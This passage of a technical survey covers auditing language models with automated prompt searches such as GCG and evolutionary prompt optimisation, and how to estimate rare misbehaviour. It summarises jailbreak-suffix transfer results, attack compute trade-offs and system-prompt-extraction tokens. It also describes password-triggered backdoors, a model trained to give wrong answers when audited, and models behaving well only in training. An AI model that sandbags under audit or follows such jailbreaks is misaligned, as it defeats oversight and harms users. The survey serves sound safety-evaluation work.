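For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3 from the original. The search found a garbled prompt containing "of stars" and a misspelt "effect", with a divergence of only 4.4. Searches that started from GPT-4's guess ended closer to the original than the guess in 92% of cases, but they could keep the guess's key words. Searches that started from arbitrary tokens ended closer than GPT-4's guess in only 54% of cases.

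In a similar experiment, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, worked out what individual tokens contribute. They had Pythia-6.9B continue passages from Wikipedia, then used GCG to find ten-token prompts that led to the same continuations. They could shorten 73% of the 208 prompts they found without changing the continuation, deleting an average of 2.6 tokens from each of those. The deleted tokens were probably there only because the search fixes the prompt's length.

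The last token was almost always necessary. It usually led naturally into the continuation, whereas most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training data. When Rakotonirina and colleagues replaced the other tokens, they found that some were fillers, which could be swapped for hundreds of unrelated tokens. Others could be replaced only by closely related ones, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". One prompt that led to "attack the body's own tissues" contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies". The original passage was about an autoimmune reaction, so an auditor could have guessed the topic from the unreadable prompt.

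Models can also get information from garbled text. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of a text, added exclamation marks, and searched for a garbled version from which two small models could reconstruct the original. They then gave this version to five other models, along with a question in plain English.

| Text given to the five models | Correct answers about invented entities | Correct answers to easy maths problems |
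|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled words, before the search | 54% | 27% |

The search therefore added something that the shuffled words lacked, and this also helped models that were not used in the search. But the garbled text still contained many of the original words, and the results were much worse when Duan and colleagues excluded them. They also found that a model's internal representation of the garbled text became much more like that of the original once it had processed the relevant words of the question. The same tokens might therefore mean something else, or nothing, in a different context.

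The 2025 study by Melamed and colleagues offers some support for the artefact interpretation. Simple classifiers trained on models' activations distinguished found prompts from ordinary ones with high accuracy using only a few features. The same method did little better than chance at separating two sets of ordinary prompts. So a model can represent two prompts quite differently even when they produce similar outputs. However, setting the most distinctive features to zero changed the outputs about as much for ordinary prompts as for found ones. If gibberish worked through its own mechanism, this should have disrupted the found prompts more.

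Together these experiments show that gibberish can carry an ordinary meaning. But the evil-twin and garbled-text searches started with an ordinary text and looked for its equivalent. An auditor who searches for a prompt that forces a target string starts without such a text, and the prompt they find may have no ordinary equivalent. For example, the tokens that made Llama-2 produce a random 19-digit number probably don't correspond to any plain request, except one that includes the number.

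### Searching for readable prompts

An auditor can avoid some of this uncertainty by making the search favour readable text. The usual measure of fluency is perplexity. For a prompt of *m* tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i=2}^{m} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 180 means that the model gave each token a probability of 1 in 180, on average (using the geometric mean). ARCA's fluency term is the average log-probability used to calculate perplexity, and Jones and colleagues gave it a weight between 0 and 1. They also used fixed openings, such as "She said", which guarantee an ordinary start, but gibberish can still follow.

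Melamed and colleagues added a perplexity penalty to their search for evil twins to make the prompts more fluent, but the search without the penalty matched the original instruction better in 70% of cases. They also removed about 15,000 tokens that don't occur in English text from Vicuna's vocabulary of 32,000. This left fewer strange characters in the prompts and made no significant difference to the match.

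With a single penalty, the auditor has to decide in advance how much effect to give up for fluency. Evolutionary prompt optimisation tries several penalties at once. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar introduced it in 2024, under the name "fluent dreaming", to find text that activates a chosen part of a model. For each weight λ, the algorithm keeps the prompt with the highest value of

$$f(x) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}),$$

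where *f*(*x*) is the activation and *n* is the number of tokens. In each round it proposes swaps, mostly as GCG does, and keeps the best candidate for every weight. Here is an invented example with four candidates:

| Prompt | Activation | Average log-probability | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −9 | **20** | 2 | −25 |
| B | 14 | −5 | 14 | **4** | −11 |
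| C | 6 | −3 | 6 | 0 | **−9** |
| D | 10 | −7 | 10 | −4 | −25 |

The algorithm keeps A, B and C because each scores highest at one weight. D can't score highest at any weight because B is both more fluent and more effective. The three prompts it keeps form a Pareto frontier, along which gaining fluency means losing effectiveness. An auditor can follow the frontier from gibberish towards ordinary text and see where the effect fades.

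*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 205 features that sparse autoencoders had identified in two models. It compared only texts whose average surprise (the logarithm of perplexity) was between 3 and 9, a range based on human writing. Evolutionary prompt optimisation activated about 95% of the features more strongly than the best examples from a large collection of text. Most of GCG's prompts were too disfluent to fall within that range.

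Graham and colleagues then added a step to get past prompts that no single token swap could improve. Every 15 rounds, their program freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some random ones, and a second language model rewrites the rest. This version reached a higher activation than the standard one on 60% of features and a lower activation on 37%.

Some of the resulting texts corrected mistaken ideas about features by revealing behaviour that the model's reaction to existing text had not. Examples from the text collection suggested that one feature responded to recent celebrities, but the search activated it more strongly with famous people from the past. Another feature had a misleading published description, and the searches showed that it responded mostly to the number "1".

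Fluency helped much less with planted behaviour. Graham and colleagues trained models to give wrong answers whenever a password appeared. Evolutionary prompt optimisation recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%, and neither recovered a longer one. Another model was trained to give wrong answers at any sign that someone was auditing it. The search failed when it optimised for the probability of wrong answers, but when it optimised for an internal signal of the trigger, its prompts produced wrong answers nearly every time. However, the researchers had trained the detector for that signal on examples of the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't have.

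### Does fluency make prompts easier to interpret?

Cardoso and colleagues doubt that unreadable prompts are informative about ordinary use, at least in searches for prompts that activate a chosen feature. They compared ADAPT, their hybrid of beam search and gradient-guided swaps, with three other methods on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT achieved a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of features, evolutionary prompt optimisation on 78.6%, and the gradient-free method BEAST on 84.0%. GCG beat evolutionary prompt optimisation on 63.2%.

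That last figure seems to contradict *ContextBench* because the two studies made different comparisons. Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when scoring the prompts. They also let GCG improve six prompts independently, while the other method applied the same effort to variants of similar prompts that differed in fluency. Neither study shows that one method is better for every purpose.

They also tested fluency directly by adding a perplexity penalty to GCG. Larger penalties led to lower activations. Three raters then judged how clearly the prompts for 60 features showed the pattern that each feature responds to, and a moderate penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Prompts with higher activations tended to get better ratings (correlation 0.645), and ADAPT's prompts got the best ratings. The raters were given an explanation of each feature, so their task was easier than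 that of an auditor who must work out the pattern from the prompt alone.

These results may not carry over to searches for bad replies. Cardoso and colleagues point out that a jailbreak can work in several ways, such as suppressing refusals or diverting the model's attention, whereas an activation objective specifies which part of the model must respond. A strong activation is therefore informative even when the prompt is unreadable, but a forced reply has more possible explanations, which gives an auditor more reason to want a readable prompt.

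### Fluent by the numbers

In the 2023 competition, Straznickas and colleagues noticed that their optimised prompts read worse than ordinary text of the same perplexity. One prompt had a perplexity of about 180 but was a jumble of broken markup, half-sentences and a reference to James Bond films. They called this an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

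One weakness of perplexity is that it depends on an average. Ten tokens with log-probabilities of −5 each have the same perplexity as five at −0.1 and five at −9.9. A search can therefore offset several bizarre tokens with a few highly predictable ones, and Graham and colleagues warn that very low perplexity often comes from repeating a word. The search can also exploit errors in the model that measures fluency. Straznickas and colleagues suggest using a larger model or several models, since text that gets an oddly high probability from one model may get a low probability from another.

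Graham and colleagues defend the measure with a small experiment in which five people rated the fluency of 80 texts. The ratings agreed closely with the models' average surprise (rank correlation 0.94). This doesn't contradict what Straznickas and colleagues saw, because the texts came from four methods and ranged from natural to incoherent, and a measure can rank such a mixture well while still overrating the fluency of optimised text. *ContextBench* also accepted a wide range. The upper limit, an average surprise of 9, is a perplexity of about 8,100, and the James Bond prompt would have been well within it at 5.2, although a different model measured that prompt.

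Even a prompt that reads well can work for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In *ContextBench*, a phrase about the strength of Japanese women made one model give wrong answers, though the phrase was unrelated to the password or the question. In another task, the search had to edit a story so that a politician's healthcare plan would seem "rash" rather than "sound". It added shingles, fever and a headache, which made "rash" more likely in the medical sense. In 8 of 20 stories the researchers inspected, the search inserted the target word itself. An auditor who looked only at the scores would have counted these as successes.

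### Does the prompt work on other models?

If a prompt found on one model also works on another, its effect can't depend entirely on quirks of the first model. Jones and colleagues took 100 three-token prompts that GPT-2 had completed with toxic comments and gave them to the larger GPT-3. GPT-3 produced the same first token as GPT-2 for half of the prompts and a toxic output for a fifth.

Some of this agreement probably comes from English usage that any language model would learn, such as completing "guinea" with "pig". The prompt about Barack Obama and a "legalized unborn" is more informative. GPT-2 had completed it with "child murderer", and GPT-3 completed it with "baby killer", which expresses the same idea in different words. That suggests both models were responding to what the prompt seemed to mean.

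Evil twins transferred better. When Melamed and colleagues gave the prompts they had found on Vicuna to other models, GPT-4 gave its top rating to 75 of Gemini Pro's 100 replies, 62 of its own and 36 of Claude 3 Haiku's, compared with 71 of Vicuna's. However, the searches had all started from GPT-4's readable guesses, so the other models may have been responding to words left over from those guesses. Rakotonirina and colleagues cite earlier work in which the prompts that transferred best had a larger share of English words, which fits this explanation.

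Jailbreaks have a more mixed record. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested 13 open models. They used GCG to find 20-token suffixes for 25 harmful requests, running it on the combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco models whose suffixes Zou and colleagues had reported as transferring best. They ran three searches for each combination and measured how much each suffix raised the share of harmful replies, as judged by a separate model.

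The suffixes often worked on some chat models, such as Koala-7B and MPT-7B-Chat. On six models whose developers had used preference training for safety (the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models), the average increase was close to zero. Meade and colleagues also reproduced part of the original study and got similar results for the models both studies tested. They concluded that the original claim had seemed stronger than it was because the original study tested a narrower range of models.

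Suffixes found by searching directly on the six safety-trained models didn't transfer reliably either. Those found on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa. But the suffixes found on the larger model raised its own rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points, so there was hardly any effect to transfer. Meade and colleagues also tried AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks by rewriting sentences and paragraphs, and its prompts transferred just as inconsistently.

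If a prompt found on one model also works on others, that is evidence of a shared cause, but the cause may be uninteresting. The models may have learned the same stock phrases, descend from the same original model, or split text into the same tokens. If the prompt contains a recognisable instruction, the models may be following it. To rule this out, an auditor would have to check whether the readable fragments produce the behaviour by themselves.

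A prompt's failure to transfer is weaker evidence. It shows that this sequence of tokens doesn't affect both models in the same way, but both might still misbehave after a plain sentence. The prompt may fail on the second model only because that model uses a different chat format or refuses more readily. If the behaviour was planted, an auditor should expect the prompt to fail on a clean model, which wasn't trained to respond to the trigger. Testing for transfer helps an auditor decide whether several models share a weakness, but it doesn't show whether users of any one of them will encounter it.

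### Restating the prompt in plain language

A more direct test is to restate the prompt's apparent meaning in ordinary language and check whether the model still produces the behaviour. A token search needs this extra step, whereas language models trained as investigators can write plain prompts from the start.

The auditor first deletes tokens one at a time, as Rakotonirina and colleagues did, to find the ones that matter. Several people then each write a few natural sentences saying what the remaining tokens seem to mean. They shouldn't know what the model replied, because it's easier to find a meaning in gibberish once you know the reply. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' study, the annotators' guesses about which tokens mattered agreed with the measurements, but the annotators had seen the continuation.

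The paraphrases must change more than single words, or they may keep whatever accidental feature made the prompt work. They should also leave out any instruction to produce the behaviour, since insulting someone on request shows only that the model follows instructions. If the found tokens came before or after a user's question, the auditor should keep that question in place, because Duan and colleagues' results suggest that how a model interprets gibberish depends on the surrounding text.

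Each paraphrase also needs a control. For the Obama prompt, the auditor could write 20 ordinary openings about his support for legal abortion and 20 matching ones about his position on another subject. If 14 of the first set lead to accusations of murder and only one of the second does, GPT-2 associates the topic with the accusation, and a user could get it from an ordinary prompt. If both sets lead to insults equally often, the problem extends beyond the topic of the prompt the optimiser found. Repeating the test with other politicians who support legal abortion would show whether the association is specific to Obama.

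A judge should decide whether the behaviour is present, without requiring the same wording. GPT-4's guess about the creation of new stars asks for almost the same explanation as the original instruction. It would still fail as a paraphrase under a strict comparison of probabilities, because its divergence was much higher than the garbled prompt's.

If no paraphrase has the same effect as the prompt, the auditor may have misread it, so it's worth having other people try to paraphrase it before calling it an artefact. Some prompts can't be paraphrased because every token that matters is a code fragment or part of a word. The auditor can still report these as inputs an attacker could use, but can't infer that ordinary requests would have the same effect.

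## How often would the behaviour occur without the search?

If a plain paraphrase of a found prompt also produces the behaviour, ordinary users could run into it. How often they would depends on what they send. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that an input from ordinary use is exactly *x*, and let *p*(*B* | *x*) be the probability that the model's reply to *x* shows the behaviour *B*. The model's propensity is

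$$P(B) = \sum_{x} p(x)\, p(B \mid x).$$

A token search looks for an *x* with a high *p*(*B* | *x*) and usually ignores *p*(*x*). No term in the sum is negative, so the term for a single found prompt, *p*(*x*)*p*(*B* | *x*), is a lower bound on the propensity. For gibberish prompts, this bound is tiny. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of 1 in 100,000 given the tokens before it, the prompt has a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup>, so the bound is at most 10<sup>−100</sup> even if the prompt produces the behaviour every time.

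### When is a tiny bound reassuring?

Almost any exact string is improbable, even an ordinary question. At a perplexity of 50, a 20-token question has a probability of about 10<sup>−34</sup>. Such questions matter because there are so many of them. If 10<sup>28</sup> inputs of about that probability all produce the behaviour, together they make up about one in a million of all inputs.

Gibberish prompts remain improbable even when their probabilities are added together. There are about 10<sup>90</sup> possible 20-token prompts. If every one with a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup> or less produced the behaviour, together they would still account for at most about one 20-token input in 8 billion. An auditor who has found only strings like these, and whose paraphrases all failed to produce the behaviour, has little reason to expect it in ordinary use.

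If only two of the 20 tokens found by the search matter and the other 18 could be anything, the probability is about 10<sup>−10</sup> instead of 10<sup>−100</sup>. Deleting tokens one at a time to see which ones matter therefore helps to estimate how often the behaviour would occur, as well as to interpret the prompt.

The bound is not reassuring when somebody chooses the input on purpose, because an attacker who has the string can send it as often as they like and publish it for others to copy. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give further reasons to care about rare inputs: some failures would be unacceptable even once, and inputs that were rare in training may become common later.

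The hardest case they consider is a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it is still in training. They suggest defining an artificial distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic on inputs drawn from it. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model couldn't meet it by accident.

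The measured rate of a behaviour can depend heavily on the mix of inputs. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study by Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, measured unsanctioned behaviour without a search, by running models in 11 test environments and counting cases. It reports 532 cases in 8,307 runs for Claude Opus 4.5, or 6.4%. All 532 came from two environments, which also accounted for two-thirds of the runs. Giving the 11 environments equal weight would reduce the figure to 1.8%. Neither figure is the rate among real users, and the study notes that some cases may reflect the model's confusion about the task.

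### Reweighting what the search finds

Counting cases works well at 6%, but at one in 10 million an auditor who tests 65,000 inputs will almost always count zero. Importance sampling deals with this by drawing inputs from a different distribution *q*, under which the behaviour is common, and then correcting for the change. If *M*(*x*) is the model's output and *t* the output that the auditor is worried about,

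$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, \mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the output is *t* and 0 otherwise.

Suppose users send only two inputs, A with probability 0.999 and B with probability 0.001, and only B produces the behaviour. Ten inputs drawn from users would probably all be A. If *q* instead chooses A and B equally often, each B counts for 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each A counts for zero, so five of each give an average of 0.001, the true rate. Four Bs in ten draws would give 0.0008, and six would give 0.0012. Without the weights, the auditor would report about 50%, which is the rate under *q* rather than among users.

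The method can fail badly if *q* rarely draws an input that produces the behaviour. For example, if users send another such input, C, with probability 0.004, the true rate rises to 0.005. If C has a probability of only 1 in 10,000 under *q*, most runs never draw it and give an estimate of about 0.001. The rare run that draws C gives that draw a weight of 40, so its estimate is far too high. An auditor has only one run, so cannot rely on the estimate being correct on average over many.

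Reweighting requires *q*(*x*), the probability that the search visits a given prompt. GCG doesn't provide it, because it always moves to the best candidate and keeps no account of how likely it was to arrive there. Wu and Hilton adapted GCG's swaps into a random walk that visits prompts in known proportions:

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{M_t(x)}{T}\right).$$

Here *M<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the logit of the target token (the raw score that the model converts into a probability), and *T* controls how strongly the walk favours high logits. At each step, the algorithm:

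1. picks a position in the prompt at random and computes the gradient there;
2. draws a replacement token, favouring tokens that are common in the original distribution and that the gradient predicts will raise the logit;
3. runs the model on the new prompt and accepts or rejects the swap at random, with odds that keep the walk in line with *q*.

The method discards the early part of the walk and reweights the remaining prompts. Wu and Hilton call it MHIS, after the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm that supplies the acceptance rule. A simpler version, ITGIS, uses gradients to adjust each token's probability separately, so it can't represent a behaviour that depends on a combination of tokens.

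They compared both with quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which doesn't search for a working prompt. QLD records the model's final activations for ordinary inputs and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so that 65,536 real activations yield more than 4 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the target. This relies on the two parts being independent, which a lack of correlation doesn't guarantee.

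The tests used three tiny transformers and eight artificial distributions, such as random Spanish words or fragments of Python code, in which every token was independent of the others. The targets were single tokens that the models produced, under greedy decoding, between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton established the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, and then allowed each method roughly 65,536 runs. They scored an estimate *r̂* of a true rate *r* by

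$$\frac{r}{\hat r} - \ln\frac{r}{\hat r} - 1,$$

which is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. These are the averages:

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all targets | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

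Searching for inputs did better than extrapolating from activations, and the method derived from GCG did best on the largest model. But its score of 1.48 is slightly worse than the score for overestimating every rate tenfold, so the estimates are rough even on tiny models.

The scores also overstate how well every method works. Many estimates were exactly zero, where the scoring formula is undefined, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs using the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that an auditor wouldn't have those rates. They repeated the comparison with a score that allows zeros. For the rarest targets, both search methods often found no working input and returned zero, while QLD usually overestimated the rate.

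Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on activations, but approaches the behaviour in stages. For example, it would treat a one-in-100-million event as eight successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the others on two models and tied with QLD on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer that bias, even though it causes more false alarms.

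This work is not yet close to auditing a chat model. Nobody can write down the exact probability of every message that users might send, although Wu and Hilton suggest that a second language model could stand in for the users. Single tokens are also a poor substitute for behaviour that unfolds over a conversation. The more recent *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) still checks its estimators on a simple event, the presence of a given token in the output, because precise reference probabilities are available for it.

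Any estimate that depends on finding inputs also has a theoretical limit. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

### A greedy success may be rare when the model samples

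Most chat products sample their replies, so *p*(*B* | *x*) is usually somewhere between 0 and 1, but under greedy decoding it can only be 0 or 1. Suppose the search finds a prompt that makes each of ten target tokens the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.5. Greedy decoding produces the target every time. At temperature 1, where tokens are sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, the exact target appears about once in a thousand replies. Other wordings might show the same behaviour, so the auditor has to sample replies and judge them to estimate *p*(*B* | *x*).

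Greedy decoding can also hide a behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open chat models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

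At this scale, even a low error rate in the judge matters. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can make mistakes. Human review is most needed for requests with only one or two flagged replies.

Sampling 10,000 replies to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the replies. They add a steering vector to the model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, then weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. A harmful reply that steering makes 1,000 times as likely gets a weight of 1/1,000. To keep the weights manageable, they can mix the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first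 few tokens.

This method matched brute-force sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the replies. With 500 replies, it could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, even though 500 ordinary replies would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, using leading but harmless questions. The method needs white-box access, and its estimates for the rarest cases are hard to check because the brute-force figures are uncertain too. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

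An auditor may need only a lower bound. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a profile of a non-profit AI research lab, describes the lab's "propensity bound", which gives a minimum for how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a criterion stated in plain language. A standard way to derive such a bound is to take any distribution *q* over replies that show the behaviour. Since the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms,

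$$\log p(B \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log q(y)\big].$$

If *q* always gives the same unwanted reply, and the model gives that reply with probability one in a million, the bound is one in a million. If *q* is spread evenly over 100 unwanted replies, each with that same probability under the model, the bound rises to one in 10,000. Token forcing corresponds to a *q* with a single reply, so the probability of the target string is a lower bound on *p*(*B* | *x*), though often a very loose one.

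Transluce uses reinforcement learning to train language models to write realistic prompts, and uses its bound to guide them. Transluce found ordinary-seeming prompts that led open models to encourage self-harm. The bound still leaves *p*(*x*) unknown because an optimiser chose the prompts, but these prompts are much more likely than gibberish to resemble something a user would write.

A search can also take sampling into account from the start. Beyer and colleagues worked out how an attacker should divide a fixed amount of computation between improving a prompt and sampling replies to it. One round of GCG takes about as much computation as generating 92 replies of 256 tokens, yet most attacks optimise for hundreds of rounds and then generate one reply. Moving computation into sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation, or matched the old rates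 with as little as a hundredth of it.

Sampling more replies can also reverse a comparison between models. After 250 rounds of ordinary GCG, a single reply was harmful for 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When Beyer and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of 50 replies was harmful, the rates were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

They also report that, without any search or added tokens, sampling 50 replies per request from Llama 3.1 8B produced at least one harmful reply for 46% of requests, and sampling 1,000 did so for 65%. An auditor who reported only the 79% would credit the found prompts with many failures that repeated asking would have revealed. The per-reply rate also matters, because a prompt that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 replies.

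### Forecasting from the worst inputs in a sample

Estimating *p*(*B* | *x*) for individual inputs does not show how high that probability would get among a million new ones. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict this by extrapolation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They sample inputs from the distribution of interest, estimate *p*(*B* | *x*) for each, and study how the highest values grow as the sample gets larger.

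Let *Q*(*n*) be the value of *p*(*B* | *x*) that one input in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for large *n*

$$\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) \approx c - k \log n,$$

where *c* and *k* are constants. In other words, each tenfold increase in the number of inputs multiplies −log *Q* by the same factor. Suppose the worst input in 100 has a probability of 10<sup>−6</sup> and the worst in 1,000 has 10<sup>−4</sup>, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast for 10,000 inputs is then 10<sup>−2.7</sup>, or 0.2%, and for 100,000 it is 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the sample.

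The forecasting method was tested on requests, written by another model, for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, most tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 requests, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, the method's average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler forecast based on a log-normal curve fitted to the whole sample. A forecast that is too low would give a developer false confidence, and this happened 34% of the time with the method and 72% of the time with the simpler forecast.

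A similar test used system prompts for a range of jobs and personalities to check whether any would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal curve. The inputs were not adversarial, so the test is closer to what an auditor wants to know about ordinary use, though a model may choose differently when it acts than when it answers a multiple-choice question.

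Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure among *n* inputs with one reply each:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 - p(B \mid x_i)\big).$$

If 300,000 inputs each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 95% chance that at least one reply will show it, even though no single input would have looked alarming.

These forecasts depend on the sample coming from the same distribution as the later inputs, so an auditor can't add prompts from a token search. Those prompts would dominate the ten highest values and ruin the fit. Jones and colleagues remark that optimisers can find cases too rare to occur in practice and can miss others that do occur. Their own method fails if users change what they ask or if a behaviour appears abruptly beyond the range of the sample. They tested it on deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the sample.

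Angell and colleagues combined this kind of forecast with their own estimates. They first had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make harmful replies more likely. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. A rate measured on one exact prompt, whether a search found it or a user wrote it, may therefore be a very poor guide to the rate on similarly worded prompts.

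They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst case among the rest. If a share *s* of inputs has a risk above some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new inputs exceeds it is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 1% share and 200 inputs, that chance is 87%. The predictions were close to the observed values, but the test was fairly easy because a random split would put different rewordings of the same request in both groups.

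Skapars and Manino argue that plausible examples are more useful to developers as the main product of an audit than estimates of how often the behaviour occurs, because developers can inspect the examples to find the cause and train on them.

### Selection effects and intervals

A search keeps the prompts that scored best, and some of them scored well by luck. Suppose 512 candidate prompts each produce the behaviour 10% of the time, and the auditor samples 20 replies to each. There is a 71% chance that at least one prompt will produce the behaviour seven or more times, an apparent rate of 35% or higher. If the auditor samples new replies to that prompt, the rate will probably fall back towards 10%.

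The auditor should fix the prompt, the judge and the threshold for success before drawing new replies for the reported figure. This avoids what neuroscientists and statisticians call circular analysis, the mistake of choosing a result and testing it on the same data. Järviniemi and colleagues list explicit measures against it among their contributions.

Testing a claim about more than one context requires new contexts as well as new replies. An auditor who says that some tokens make a model reveal its system prompt has to try them on system prompts that the search didn't use, as Geiping and colleagues did. One reply in each of 50 randomly chosen contexts is better evidence about contexts in general than 50 replies in one context, which measure the rate only in that context.

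For a baseline, the auditor can measure how often the behaviour occurs in the same held-out contexts without the found tokens. The auditor should also report how many searches failed. If one search in ten succeeds, running five for each target raises the chance of at least one success to 41%. Either figure is legitimate, but readers can't interpret the second without knowing the number of attempts, including those with other objectives or settings that the auditor later abandoned.

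With a small number of replies, the uncertainty is large even when the result looks clear-cut. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent replies is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *r*:

$$(1 - r)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%.$$

If none of 50 replies shows the behaviour, its true rate could still be nearly 6%, and if all 50 show it, the rate could be as low as about 94% (both are one-sided limits at 95% confidence). When none of *n* replies shows the behaviour, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million replies without a case.

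A complete result might read as follows. Of 200 searches, 12 returned a prompt that worked. The auditor tried one of these prompts in 50 new contexts, and the model produced the behaviour in 31 of them with the added tokens and in 2 without them. The two-sided 95% intervals are about 47% to 75% with the tokens and 0.5% to 14% without them. These intervals account only for sampling error, not for a biased judge or for contexts that differ from those in which people use the model.

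### The same prompt on another machine

In the 2023 trojan contest, Straznickas and colleagues' success rate fell from 100% to 97% and 98% when the batch size changed, even under greedy decoding. They traced the drop to 16-bit arithmetic.

A 16-bit number holds only about three significant digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. Starting from 2,048 and adding 1 twice gives 2,048, because the program rounds down after each addition. Adding the two 1s first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. Changing the batch size can change the order in which a program adds up its intermediate results, and so slightly shift the model's scores. If two tokens are almost tied, the model may choose the other one, and it then generates every later token from a different text.

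Small numerical differences are especially likely to affect prompts found by a search, because a search that stops at its first success often stops when the target token is barely ahead. The auditor can let the search continue until the token has a clear lead, and repeat the final test with other batch sizes and, if possible, at higher precision. Recording the probabilities of the top two tokens at each step would show which successes are fragile. Under greedy decoding, a shift from 50.1% to 49.9% can turn a success into a failure, but it hardly changes how often the token appears when outputs are sampled.

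## What does a failed search show?

A token search can find nothing because no prompt of the permitted kind produces the behaviour, because the optimiser missed the prompts that do, or because the objective steered it towards something else. An auditor can call the behaviour absent only in the first case, but can't tell from the empty result alone which case applies.

Jones and colleagues faced this problem with the three-token toxic comments, on which every optimiser failed more often than it succeeded. Some of those failures may have been inevitable, because a comment might not be the greedy output of any prompt. They therefore reported normalised success rates, which count only the targets that at least one run of some optimiser reached. These rates were 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

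The normalised rate counts every target that all the runs missed as impossible. This matters little when comparing optimisers, because they share the same denominator. It matters more to an auditor who wants to know how often ARCA finds a prompt that exists. Suppose at least one run reaches 40 of 100 targets and ARCA reaches 23 on average, which gives it a normalised rate of 58%. If 60 of the targets really have a working prompt, ARCA finds only 38% of those. The normalised rate is therefore an upper limit on the figure the auditor needs, and it would fall if the comparison added an optimiser that reached targets the others had missed, even though ARCA hadn't changed.

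### Proving that no prompt exists
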